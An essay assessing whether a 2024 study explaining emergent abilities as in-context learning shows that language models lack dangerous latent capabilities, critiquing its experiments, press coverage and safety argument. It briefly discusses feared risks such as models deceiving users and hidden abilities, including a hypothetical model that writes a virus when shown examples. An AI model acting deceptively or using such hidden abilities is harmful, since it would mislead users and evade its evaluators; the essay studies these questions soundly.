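# Whether explaining emergence by in-context learning shows that language models lack dangerous latent capabilities

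## The 2024 claim and the terms it uses

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As companies built bigger models, researchers noticed that the models could do things nobody had specifically trained them to do, such as adding three-digit numbers or answering questions about social situations. Some researchers worried about what even bigger models might be able to do. By 2023 governments were discussing an "existential threat", meaning a danger to humanity's survival.

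In August 2024 the University of Bath (2024) announced that language models pose no such threat because they "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". It said that they therefore remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and that developers can keep deploying them "without safety concerns", though people can still misuse them. The announcement publicised experiments by Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, reported in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), a paper from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bath. Iryna Gurevych of Darmstadt led the team, and Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at Bath, spoke about the work in public most often. The paper concludes that the models' surprising abilities come from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and "in-context learning", which means picking up a task from examples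 in the request.

In-context learning could explain emergence without showing that language models lack dangerous latent capabilities. An ability that appears only with the right prompt may be as useful or dangerous as one that appears without prompting. Judging the issue requires defining some terms.

### Models, prompts and examples

A language model starts out as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The text a user then gives the model is the prompt. A base model only continues the prompt, so it can seem to miss the point of a question. When Lu and colleagues gave base models ordinary multiple-choice questions, the models tended to add more options, or sometimes more questions, without choosing an answer.

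Worked examples in the prompt help language models a great deal. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) gave a base model the line "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". Both completed sums are one too high, so the rule is a + b + 1, and the model answered 12 rather than 11. Nobody had stated the rule, and the model's parameters did not change.

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) break in-context learning into steps. The model extracts signals from a few pairs of inputs and answers, combines them into a rule, and applies the rule to a new input. The examples can override the usual meaning of words. Bonial and colleagues note that if the prompt shows film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped, a model can follow the swapped labels, and that it can also sort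 reviews into "Foo" and "Bar". On a web page about their study, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) present this as a sign of how much control the examples give the user.

Researchers call a test "few-shot" if the prompt contains a few worked examples and "zero-shot" if it contains none. Lu and colleagues supplied five examples in their few-shot tests.

Most people who use a chatbot give it no examples. They still get sensible answers because developers have trained the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. According to Lu and colleagues, the usual explanation is that the model already had some capacity to reason and that instruction tuning lets people communicate problems to it.

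"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" suggests that instruction tuning teaches a model to convert an instruction into something that works like a set of examples, which the model then uses through ordinary in-context learning. The paper calls this *implicit* in-context learning. Its own illustration, which it labels naive, is the question "What is 920214*2939?", which the model handles roughly as if it had first been shown several other multiplications with their answers. The paper does not claim that the model literally writes out such a list, and it leaves the mechanism to future work. The hypothesis matters a great deal to the safety argument because it extends in-context learning from prompts that contain examples to nearly everything people ask a chatbot to do.

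### Emergence

The word "emergent" came into this debate chiefly through Wei, Tay and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they argue that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

This was surprising because a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as the model grows, over many orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks can instead rise suddenly. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made the same jump, but only at 68 billion.

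Wei and colleagues also describe Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell one sense of a word from another. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers reasonably suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed trying a different design. Google later built PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no such redesign, and it scored above chance, so more scale turned out to be enough.

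This worried people because developers who cannot tell from today's model what the next one will be able to do also cannot tell whether it will be able to do something harmful. Wei and colleagues themselves listed inadvertent deception and the production of harmful content among the risks that might appear in future models. In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems and objected to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

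Wei and colleagues were more cautious about emergence than some who later used the term. They warned that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, though they did not think this fully explained emergence. They also said that abilities do not emerge at a fixed model size, since a 62-billion-parameter PaLM could do fourteen tasks that larger models could not, perhaps because of better training data.

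Lu and colleagues adopt this definition but apply it more strictly. Wei and colleagues took many of their main examples, including arithmetic, from few-shot tests. They count an ability as emergent if a larger model can do the task from examples and a smaller one cannot. Lu and colleagues regard success with examples as closer to success after training. They reason that a model trained on a task shows no emergent ability by doing it, so neither does a model that has just seen five worked examples. They call an ability "truly emergent" only if it appears without in-context learning. In-context learning itself does not qualify on their account, because smaller models already show it to a lesser degree and its growth is therefore predictable.

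So the two groups could agree on every arithmetic test score and still disagree about whether anything emerged. Lu and colleagues write that purported emergent abilities are "not truly emergent", but they do not deny that large models do things small models cannot.

### Latent hazardous abilities

To identify which of a language model's abilities might be dangerous, Lu and colleagues distinguish between formal and functional linguistic abilities. Formal abilities, such as spotting the verb in a sentence of nonsense words, concern the rules and patterns of language. Functional abilities are those people need to use language in the world, including common sense, social awareness and reasoning. Lu and colleagues argue that neither formal abilities nor skill at recalling information poses the relevant kind of danger.

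If several functional abilities have emerged with scale, however, further scaling might produce more, and nobody could predict which, because they tend not to appear in smaller models. Other writers had argued that these abilities might include reasoning and planning, and so might threaten humanity. Lu and colleagues call the potentially harmful ones "latent hazardous abilities".

"Latent" has a slightly unusual sense here. Elsewhere in AI safety, a latent ability is usually one that an existing model has but does not display under ordinary prompting. The hazard Lu and colleagues describe is mostly that new abilities might appear without warning as models grow. Evidence against that hazard is not necessarily evidence that existing models lack hidden abilities.

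In their experiments, they found no emergent functional abilities once they excluded in-context learning. They took this as grounds for "dispelling concerns over potential latent hazardous abilities".

### One conclusion in several strengths

The authors and their universities stated the result several times, in different words. TU Darmstadt's own release of 12 August 2024, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all*, had a much milder headline than Bath's.

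| Text | On the models' safety | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, Lu and colleagues | Evidence from the models' abilities "does not support this concern"; the work is "affirming their safety" | Misuse; future AI systems; a need for "ongoing vigilance" |
| Project page, Lu and colleagues | Deployment is possible "without concerns regarding latent hazardous abilities" or an existential threat | Misinformation and other harms from the way people use models |
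| Press release, University of Bath | Models are "inherently controllable, predictable and safe"; deployment can continue "without safety concerns" | Misuse, such as fake news and fraud |
| Press release, TU Darmstadt | "No evidence" that models are developing general intelligent behaviour | Other risks, such as fake news; the "(yet)" in the headline |

Some of the escalation occurs in Bath's release. The project page names the concerns that developers may set aside. The release repeats that sentence but widens its object to safety in general, and only the closing clause about misuse narrows it again. The release also opens by stating that models cannot acquire new skills, but one paragraph later it states that they cannot master them "without explicit instruction". The second claim is very different because it allows that a model may acquire a skill whenever somebody instructs it, and people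 instruct these models all the time. The release also changes the number of experiments from the paper's "over 1000" to "thousands".

The press office's reassurance has a source in the paper, whose introduction contains both the careful statement that the evidence does not support the concern and the much bolder phrase "affirming their safety". In their conclusion, Lu and colleagues go further by extending the findings to any model that hallucinates (produces fluent falsehoods) or needs careful prompting, "regardless of scale or number of modalities". They name GPT-4 as an example, but explain on the project page that they could not run their tests on it because OpenAI had not released its base version.

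Lu and colleagues state that their argument does not cover misuse, and they describe how malicious users could produce convincing phishing messages and personalised fake news. They also do not claim that future AI systems could never pose an existential threat. Gurevych, whom both universities quoted, said that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". But she then repeated that the evidence does not support the emergence of complex thinking skills, and added that "we can control the learning process of LLMs very well after all". She leaves open mainly the harm that people do with the models.

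Tayyar Madabushi kept to the stronger reading the following year. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025), he allows that "a completely different technology" might one day pose such a risk, but sees no indication that this is likely "or even possible". His later paper with Bonial and colleagues limits its account to text-only models and excludes agents and systems that use tools, a restriction that Bath's announcement lacked.

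### Advice to governments, and the press

The British government cited a preprint of the study in its discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The University of Bath release mentions the summit as a place where people had voiced fears about AI, and in it Tayyar Madabushi says it would be "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats". He also argues that the fear holds back the adoption of a useful technology and draws attention away from real problems.

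Tayyar Madabushi expanded on this in his 2025 post for policymakers. He says existential fears helped bring about the Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and he recommends that policy deal with existing threats. The most pressing, in his view, is cheap and fluent propaganda. He suggests, among other things, that social platforms make posts less visible unless verified sources back them, though he concedes that this raises free speech problems. His advice to regulate some things now but not existential risk depends on the claim that there is no evidence for such a risk, and so on how much the 2024 experiments can show.

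Journalists often broadened the claim further. The study was about language models, but GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* said that "artificial intelligence doesn't actually pose an existential risk to humans". The Engineer's *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity* and, in the Philippines, Inquirer's *AI systems are not a catastrophic threat to humans* made similar claims in their headlines. Moul (2024), in *AI Models Like ChatGPT Do Not Pose An "Existential Threat" To Humanity*, followed the Bath release closely, including its advice on regulation.

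Other reports kept more of the qualifications. Christoph Schwaiger's *Don't worry AI won't kill off humanity*, in Tom's Guide, has the most reassuring headline, but it reports that the findings exclude misuse and future systems. It also points out that they concerned the models of the day, while OpenAI was promising successors that would reason better and act independently. In Germany, heise online's *Study* reported that the team would not rule out a threat from AI. The *Frankfurter Rundschau* put both the finding and the caveat in its headline, which the TU Darmstadt laboratory translated for its own news page as *ChatGPT & co. are dumber than expected* (2024), followed by "but still a threat".

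## What the experiments behind the claim measured

The Bath announcement drew on more than a thousand experiments with language models that were released between 2019 and 2023 and are now long out of date. Lu and colleagues tested 20 models from four families: GPT, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. The models ranged in size from T5-small, with 60 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. The team tested GPT-3 as a base model, called "davinci", and in two instruction-tuned versions.

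Lu and colleagues took most of their 22 tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Earlier researchers had identified 17 BIG-bench tasks as emergent in GPT-3. Lu and colleagues kept 14 and dropped three that call for free-form answers, which a program cannot easily mark. For comparison, they added seven randomly chosen BIG-bench tasks that earlier work had not called emergent, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

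The tasks are short questions with a right answer. In one Implicatures question, one person asks whether another is afraid, the other replies that sharks never attack anybody, and the model must classify the reply as yes or no. Social IQA has questions about people's behaviour in everyday social situations. Strange stories is a psychological test of how well the reader understands what characters feel. In Tracking shuffled objects, the model must identify who is holding which ball after a series of swaps.

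Lu and colleagues ran the tasks both without examples and with five. Because base models often fail to choose an answer, they rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences for the model to complete with the answer. They scored most responses with BERTScore, a program that measures how close two pieces of text are in meaning, and counted a response as correct if it was closer to the right option than to any wrong one. Three tasks with numbers or code words as answers required an exact match. They also gave instruction-tuned models five examples to check that this method could detect emergence, and the emergent results from earlier work reappeared.

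Only 13 of the 20 models, the GPT and T5 models, were tested on all 22 tasks. The seven Falcon and LLaMA models were tested on four: Logical deduction, Social IQA, GSM8K and Tracking shuffled objects. The only base model with more than 40 billion parameters was davinci, so the findings about very large base models come from davinci alone.

### What the largest base model did without examples

The central result is davinci's performance with no instruction tuning and no examples in the prompt. Under these conditions, the model should be unable to use in-context learning, so any ability it shows must come from something else. A task counted as emergent if davinci beat random guessing and its score was not predictable from those of smaller GPT models.

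| Davinci's result without examples | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No better than chance (9) | Causal judgement, English proverbs, Rhyming, Tracking shuffled objects, GSM8K, Codenames, Figure of speech detection, Logical deduction, Modified arithmetic |
| Above chance but predictable, so not emergent (9) | Implicatures, Commonsense QA, Analytic entailment, Common morpheme, Fact checker, Phrase relatedness, Physical intuition, Social IQA, Strange stories |
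| Above chance and unpredictable, but by less than 5% (2) | Misconceptions, Strategy QA |
| Clearly emergent (2) | Nonsense words grammar, Hindu knowledge |

In the nonsense words grammar task, a model has to spot the verb among made-up words. This tests a formal ability, which Lu and colleagues regard as harmless. In the Hindu knowledge task, a model answers questions about Hindu mythology, which it can do from memory. Of the two, only Hindu knowledge is among the 14 tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent. The paper therefore reports no emergent functional abilities.

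Strategy QA fits this conclusion less well. Its yes-or-no questions need unstated intermediate steps, such as working out whether frost is common at some college graduations. Lu and colleagues examined 50 of the questions and judged that a model could answer 27 from memory alone. They set the task aside because davinci did only marginally better than guessing. That is reasonable, but it makes the result of "no emergent functional abilities" depend partly on how far above guessing a score must be to count.

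The nine predictable tasks matter more. Davinci beat chance on all of them, but Lu and colleagues did not count them as emergent because its performance could be predicted from that of smaller models. Five are functional tasks on which memory hardly helps: Social IQA, Strange stories, Implicatures, Commonsense QA and Analytic entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Of the 14 tasks formerly called emergent, 11 lost that label. Davinci failed four of those 11, but it beat chance on the other seven, which lost the label only because the improvement was predictable.

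For these seven tasks, the experiments support the claim that people could have predicted the ability, but not the claim that davinci lacked it. An ability can be predictable and still be present, as when a child who reads a little better every year becomes able to read a newspaper.

The definition of a predictable score is also imprecise. The comparison covers four base GPT models, with 117 million, 1.6 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any trend has only three points before a 26-fold jump in size. The definition sets no numerical limit on how far the score of the largest model, davinci, may depart from that trend. The results also changed with the format of the question. When Lu and colleagues asked for a letter, as in an ordinary multiple-choice exam, davinci beat chance on Codenames, a word-association task it had failed before. Its score on Physical intuition was no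 longer predictable, though they discount that task as largely a matter of memory.

The automatic scores may also be unreliable. One author marked 50 base-model responses per task by hand. On Implicatures, the score fell from 58% to 6%, compared with 48% expected from guessing. On Nonsense words grammar, it fell from 34% to 22%, just below the 24% expected from guessing, so one of the two clearly emergent results may be an artifact of the automatic scoring. On Commonsense QA, it rose from 36% to 54%, far above the 20% expected from guessing. Social IQA and Strange stories stayed slightly above chance, at 38% against 34% and 28% against 21%, but 50 responses are too few to distinguish such margins from luck.

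Lu and colleagues conclude that the hand check does not change their result, because BERTScore mostly overestimated the models and the one task with a marked improvement, Commonsense QA, was predictable anyway. This is a fair defence of the claim that nothing functional emerged. But a model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would get about half of the Implicatures questions right, so a score of 6% suggests that it mostly gave no usable answer. Such a test partly measures whether the model recognises what kind of answer the question requires. Lu and colleagues say that the base models did understand the tasks, since they answered "yes" or "no" on Causal judgement, but Implicatures looks like an exception.

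### Do instructions work like examples?

Lu and colleagues argue that instruction-tuned models use implicit in-context learning to answer such questions without examples, and that their success is therefore not evidence of a separate ability to reason.

"Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" compares two very different models to test whether instruction tuning is another way of using in-context learning. Flan-T5-large is an instruction-tuned model with 770 million parameters, run without examples. Adding examples does not improve its scores, so the researchers took it to be too small for ordinary in-context learning. GPT-J is a base model with 6.7 billion parameters, run with five examples, which do improve its scores. The researchers reasoned that the two models should succeed on much the same tasks if instruction tuning is another way of using in-context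 learning, and on largely different tasks if it gives a model something fundamentally different.

Lu and colleagues left out Modified arithmetic, which requires examples by design. On 16 of the remaining 21 tasks, either both models clearly beat chance or neither did. They differed on Hindu knowledge, Codenames, Analytic entailment, Logical deduction and Implicatures. Some of these differences have simple explanations. For instance, GPT-J is larger and can store more mythology, and the wording of Codenames is especially difficult for a model without instruction tuning.

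Coin flips would produce agreement on ten or eleven of the 21 tasks, so the models do seem to have something in common, but it need not be in-context learning. Both models may have acquired some modest abilities when they learned to predict text, and instructions and examples may be two ways of getting a model to use them. The models would then also succeed on much the same tasks. This is close to the explanation that Lu and colleagues want to replace, and the overlap test does not distinguish between them. Nor does overlap count against reasoning, since two models that could both reason would presumably solve many of the same reasoning problems.

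The 16 agreements may simply reflect differences in task difficulty. Models that learned in different ways will often both solve easy tasks and both fail very hard ones, and the 16 include tasks that both models failed. A better test would use tasks of similar difficulty on which the two theories predict different results.

The choice of Flan-T5-large is also a problem. Lu and colleagues chose it because examples do not help it, yet they suggest that instruction-tuned models may solve tasks with the same mechanism that makes examples useful. They also write that converting instructions for use by this mechanism would be fairly easy for "a very large model", which Flan-T5-large is not. Instruction tuning may have already given it everything that examples could add, in which case its failure to improve with examples would not show that it was too small for in-context learning.

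On their project page, Lu and colleagues give several other reasons to prefer implicit in-context learning. Models make up facts, sometimes fail after a small change of wording, and can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. They argue that none of this would happen if models could reason. They also say their theory is simpler because it relies on an established ability. These failures are good evidence against reliable general reasoning but weaker evidence against patchy reasoning, which would also fail in these ways. The theory is also less simple than they suggest, because it needs an additional step from the instruction to the implied examples, and Lu and colleagues have not shown that models take this step.

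Lu and colleagues then compared Flan-T5-large with two instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 that have more than 200 times as many parameters. Without examples, the results matched on 16 of 22 tasks, and they inferred that further scaling would probably not change this pattern. But they counted a model as able to solve a task if it beat chance, so on a yes-or-no test, a model that gets 60% right would count the same as one that gets 95% right.

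In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) question whether the findings remain relevant to later models. Lu and colleagues had chosen GSM8K partly because even the latest models struggled with it, but by the time of this survey Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4%. That score shows that davinci's failures are a poor guide to what later language models can do. It does not refute implicit in-context learning, since Claude is instruction-tuned, and it does not isolate the effect of size, because developers also changed how they trained their models.

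### Evidence from inside the models

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial take the overlap in solved tasks as a sign of a common mechanism. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues looked for a common mechanism more directly. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in several small language models on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital.

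Davidson and colleagues first recorded the activity of each attention head while the model was doing the task correctly. They then gave the model an uninformative prompt, such as one with the answers shuffled, and restored the recorded activity of one head at a time to see how much this raised the probability of the right answer. They added up the recorded activity of the 20 heads that raised it most to get a "function vector", which can make a model do the task when inserted about a third of the way through its layers. They made one set of vectors from examples and another from instructions. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% without any instruction in the prompt.

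Prompts with instructions and prompts with examples shared only seven of their top 20 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only four in those with 8 billion. One would expect them to share most of these heads if instruction tuning simply turned instructions into implied examples. The overlap is still much greater than chance, since two random selections of 20 from the larger model's more than 1,000 heads would share fewer than one on average. The base and instruction-tuned versions had the same number of shared heads. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the additional training seems to create an alternative way of working out the task.

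This counts against the strongest version of implicit in-context learning, though a weaker version could still be true. The mechanisms partly overlap, and the shared heads behave more similarly in later layers. Davidson and colleagues also say that their method found no common representation, but that they cannot prove none exists. Another of their results fits the idea that instructions bring out abilities a base model already has. When they inserted instruction vectors from instruction-tuned models into the corresponding base models, three base models were almost as accurate as their tuned versions were with the same kind of vector.

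### The 2025 follow-up

The overlap test compared two models that differed in size, design and training data. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, removed these differences by comparing each instruction-tuned model with its own base version. They trained 90 instruction-tuned models, starting from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and from Mistral 7B. For the main experiments, they trained on 20,000 items drawn from 37 tasks. They tested whether the tuned models, given no examples, did well on the same tasks that the base models did well on when given examples.

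They also trained some models to write their own examples before answering, then gave those examples to the base model to check whether a tuned model could produce useful examples for unfamiliar tasks.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between the instruction-tuned models and their base versions in all three cases. They use a rank correlation, which is 1 if two models' scores put the tasks in the same order of difficulty and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Their scores for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 21 tests give a correlation of about 0.68 between the ordinary tuned model and the base model with examples. The correlation is still about 0.66 if one takes only the 16 tests with a listed chance level and measures each score from that level. This suggests that the correlation doesn't merely reflect the mixture of tests, in which translation scores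 run low and guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right.

In separate experiments on language inference, the ordinary tuned model had a correlation of 0.776 with the model that wrote its own examples and 0.713 with the base model that received those examples. The correlation between the example-writing model and the base model was only 0.357, which was not statistically significant. Bigoulaeva and colleagues attribute this to the small number of tasks.

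The individual scores show more than the correlations do. These are percentages for the larger Llama 2:

| Test | Chance | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Instruction-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Social IQA, social situations | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
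| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

On GSM8K and Social IQA, examples in the prompt and instruction tuning have nearly the same effect, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues expected. The base model's score of 0.7% on GSM8K is far worse than guessing, so it cannot reflect the model's arithmetic ability alone. With examples in the prompt and no change to its parameters, the same model got more than half of the questions right.

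The two models' scores differ greatly on SNLI, but the tuned model had trained on SNLI, so its high score is no surprise. QNLI was not in the training data, although related tasks were, and the tuned model beat chance on it by almost 12 percentage points while the base model with examples barely beat chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues allow for such cases by saying that the instruction-tuning data has its own influence. Their stronger claim, that tuned models solve nothing that base models cannot solve with examples, is about the tests from outside the training categories, such as Social IQA and Tracking shuffled objects.

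Scoring was also a problem here. The ordinary instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 1.9% on GSM8K, while its base version scored 62.3% with examples. The tuned model tended to add irrelevant text, and sometimes repeated all the options and marked its choice with an emoji, so the scoring program had trouble matching its answers. Its failure to answer in the expected form is little evidence of whether it could do the mathematics.

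Bigoulaeva and colleagues also made the questions harder to read. They had ChatGPT rewrite the Social IQA prompt in six increasingly convoluted versions. Accuracy fell from 61% to 53% for the tuned model and from 64% to 48% for the base model with examples. When they translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic, both models' accuracy fell almost to chance. The researchers take the parallel decline as further evidence that the two kinds of model work in similar ways. This is fairly weak evidence, because almost any language model would do worse with a confusing prompt or a language it hardly knows.

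The follow-up is better evidence than the overlap test that instruction tuning mostly builds on what a model learned from its original training data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that it creates no fundamentally new capabilities. Under the older explanation, the capacity was also there before instruction tuning, so the two sides agree on this point but disagree about what the capacity is. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call it extrapolation from patterns in the training data, which they distinguish from both memory and reasoning. A correlation between test scores can't show whether that description is right.

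Neither study tested a dangerous ability. The 2024 tasks range from rhymes and proverbs to logic puzzles, and the 2025 study added reading comprehension, translation and summarisation. The tasks closest to the "reasoning and planning" that Lu and colleagues list as potentially hazardous are school mathematics, putting objects in order and keeping track of swapped balls. No task in either study required a model to deceive anyone, break into a computer or carry out a plan over many steps. Neither study measured how scores on its tasks relate to such abilities.

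## The steps from in-context learning to safety

Lu and colleagues never set out their safety argument step by step. Its parts lie scattered over the paper, the project page and the public statements. In order, they are:

1. Apparent emergence is in-context learning. In the paper, Lu and colleagues write that the supposed emergent abilities "result from a combination of in-context learning, model memory, and linguistic knowledge".
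2. In-context learning grows predictably. It and instruction tuning appear in smaller models too, "albeit to a lesser degree, and are thus predictable".
3. Whatever is predictable and prompted is controllable. On the project page, Lu and colleagues write that the lack of emergent reasoning "underscores their user controllability".
4. Only unpredictable, unprompted abilities were dangerous. Of in-context learning and instruction tuning, the paper has: "This predictability means they are not 'emergent', nor do they pose a threat".
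5. So there is no existential threat. The project page speaks of "establishing the absence of an existential threat to humanity".

The experiments only partly support the opening claim about in-context learning. Even if that claim were entirely true, the conclusion would still depend on the three claims that follow it, which the experiments barely address.

### Three meanings of "latent"

One problem with this argument is that "latent" has at least three meanings. An ability can be unforecast, meaning that tests on smaller models gave no sign of it. It can be hidden, meaning that an existing model has it but ordinary prompts do not bring it out. Or it can be unprompted, meaning that the model uses it without being asked.

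Lu and colleagues first use "latent hazardous abilities" to mean abilities that no one predicted. The meaning shifts in their conclusion, where they write that following instructions "does not imply the possibility of latent, potentially-dangerous abilities", which sounds like a claim about what existing models contain. In the University of Bath announcement, Tayyar Madabushi rejects the fear that a model "will go away and do something completely unexpected", which would involve acting unprompted as well as surprising people.

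A capability can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, a model might be able to write a working computer virus only if the prompt contains three examples of one. Its developers might have predicted this from smaller models, and it would never write a virus unasked, but anyone who tested it without examples would miss the ability.

The experiments provide evidence about unforecast abilities because they compared GPT-3 with smaller models on the same tasks. They provide little evidence about hidden abilities, because taking the examples out of the prompt removes one of the main ways to bring an ability out. In the 2025 follow-up, a base model that almost never solved school mathematics problems without examples solved more than half of them with examples. The experiments provide no evidence about unprompted action, since every trial consisted of a question and an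 answer.

### Smooth skills and sudden successes

A little in-context learning in small models is a reason to expect more of it in larger ones, but a developer can't predict from it which tasks a larger model will be able to finish.

Consider a task with ten steps, all of which have to go right. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes the task 0.8 to the tenth power of the time, or about 11%. The same sum for other cases gives:

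| Reliability per step | Success on ten steps | Success on fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

When reliability per step rises from 80% to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, success on the ten-step task rises more than fivefold. Success on the fifty-step task barely rises until the model is very reliable at each step. The shape of the curve matters more than the exact figures, which are only illustrative because real models sometimes notice and correct their errors.

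In fairness to Lu and colleagues, anyone who knows the number of steps in a task and the reliability of each can in principle predict the jump. In practice, somebody must first have thought of the task, divided it into the right steps and measured how reliable each one is. A smooth curve for general skill gives no warning of a harmful task that nobody has thought of.

Wei and colleagues, who had warned about all-or-nothing scoring, looked for hidden progress on six BIG-bench tasks. They found that the probability models gave to the right answer was already rising in small models whose scores were still close to guessing. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. The best-known version of the point about hidden progress is that accuracy can jump while the underlying probabilities follow a smooth and predictable curve. The textbook-style survey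 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes it from a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues.

Schaeffer and colleagues' finding is often cited as a reason to worry less about emergence, and it probably is one for someone studying how models learn. But safety often depends on whether a model can complete a task. A model that can do nine of the ten steps in a dangerous task still can't complete it, and people may not notice how capable the model has become until it can do the tenth.

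Tayyar Madabushi's later work contains a very similar idea. In their summary of the 2024 results, Bonial and colleagues explain emergent abilities as in-context learning that grows more powerful with scale, with models "eventually reaching a critical point where they can solve specific tasks". If in-context learning improves smoothly but models can solve particular tasks only after critical points, a developer still needs to know where those points are.

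Niu, Dutta and colleagues, including Gurevych and Tayyar Madabushi, tested predictability more directly in *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025). They used Pythia, a family of base models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers saved copies throughout training. In one task, the prompt gave a few English words with their translations, and the model had to translate another. Larger models did steadily better, and the team could fit a smooth curve to the scores. This supports Lu and colleagues, though fitting a curve to existing scores is weaker evidence than forecasting them beforehand.

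Results on the other tasks were less orderly. When the model only had to repeat a random sequence from earlier in the prompt, the ability appeared abruptly between steps 512 and 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The jump remained when the researchers measured probability instead of accuracy, which is the usual way to make such jumps disappear. They suspect that copies of the model saved at shorter intervals might show a more gradual rise. Scores also jumped with model size. On one version of the copying task, the 70-million-parameter model scored 6.5%, the 160-million-parameter model 45.4%, and the 410-million-parameter model 96.3%.

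Bigger models sometimes did worse. In another task, the model had to infer from examples that it should copy the first item of a four-item list. Scores rose from 62% at 410 million parameters to 86% at 2.8 billion, then fell to 68% at 6.9 billion and recovered only to 78% at 12 billion. Extending the early trend would have greatly overestimated the larger models' scores.

In the most complex task, the model had to complete a sentence as if two countries had swapped capitals. Performance fluctuated more during training than it did for translation, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the task's heavier demands on reasoning. They conclude that their findings challenge the fear that abilities such as deceiving users could emerge "without any early warning signs". This conclusion seems much too strong, because none of their tasks involved deception, and performance on the task closest to reasoning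 was among the least regular.

Better methods may make some jumps predictable. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. At first the two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began its final rise. Wu and Lo use these patterns to predict the model size at which a score will start to rise sharply and how it will change afterwards. Their method works only for abilities that already have a test.

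Human forecasters have a poor record even with well-known tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, reports that in 2021 they greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They underestimated progress again in a forecasting contest for 2023, and experts in the field did worse than the forecasters. These predictions had to allow for better training methods as well as larger models, so they do not isolate the effect of size. But developers change both at once, and people have to deal with the resulting models.

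### Who has the control?

In his 2025 post for policymakers, Tayyar Madabushi argues that following examples implies a lack of autonomy because completing a task from examples "requires explicit and clear instructions beyond the most obvious tasks". If he is right, a model will do few complicated tasks without explicit instructions.

This limits only what a model does unasked. A model may still do harmful things when somebody clearly asks for them, and the person writing the prompt may be the one others need protection from. Lu and colleagues count this as misuse and set it aside, which is consistent with their focus on the fear of a model acting on its own. But then "controllable" means that a model does what its user wants, which is a rather narrow kind of safety.

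Lu and colleagues count models' sensitivity to wording as evidence against reasoning, but it is also a reason to doubt that users control the models well. If a small change of wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one, users cannot be sure what their instructions will produce. Hallucination raises the same problem, because nobody asked for the falsehoods. We can find out how far models stay within their prompts only by observing their behavior, not from a theory of how they solve test questions.

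### Abilities that developers train on purpose

Under Lu and colleagues' strict definition, an ability is not emergent if the model was trained or prompted for it, however alarming the ability is. This definition is a problem only when readers take "not emergent" to mean "not a threat".

Bonial and colleagues give the example of a model trained to play chess that then beats human players. They do not consider this a sign of general, advanced reasoning, and few people would disagree. If developers instead trained a model to break into computer networks, that skill would be no more emergent than the chess skill, and they would expect it, but the model would still be dangerous.

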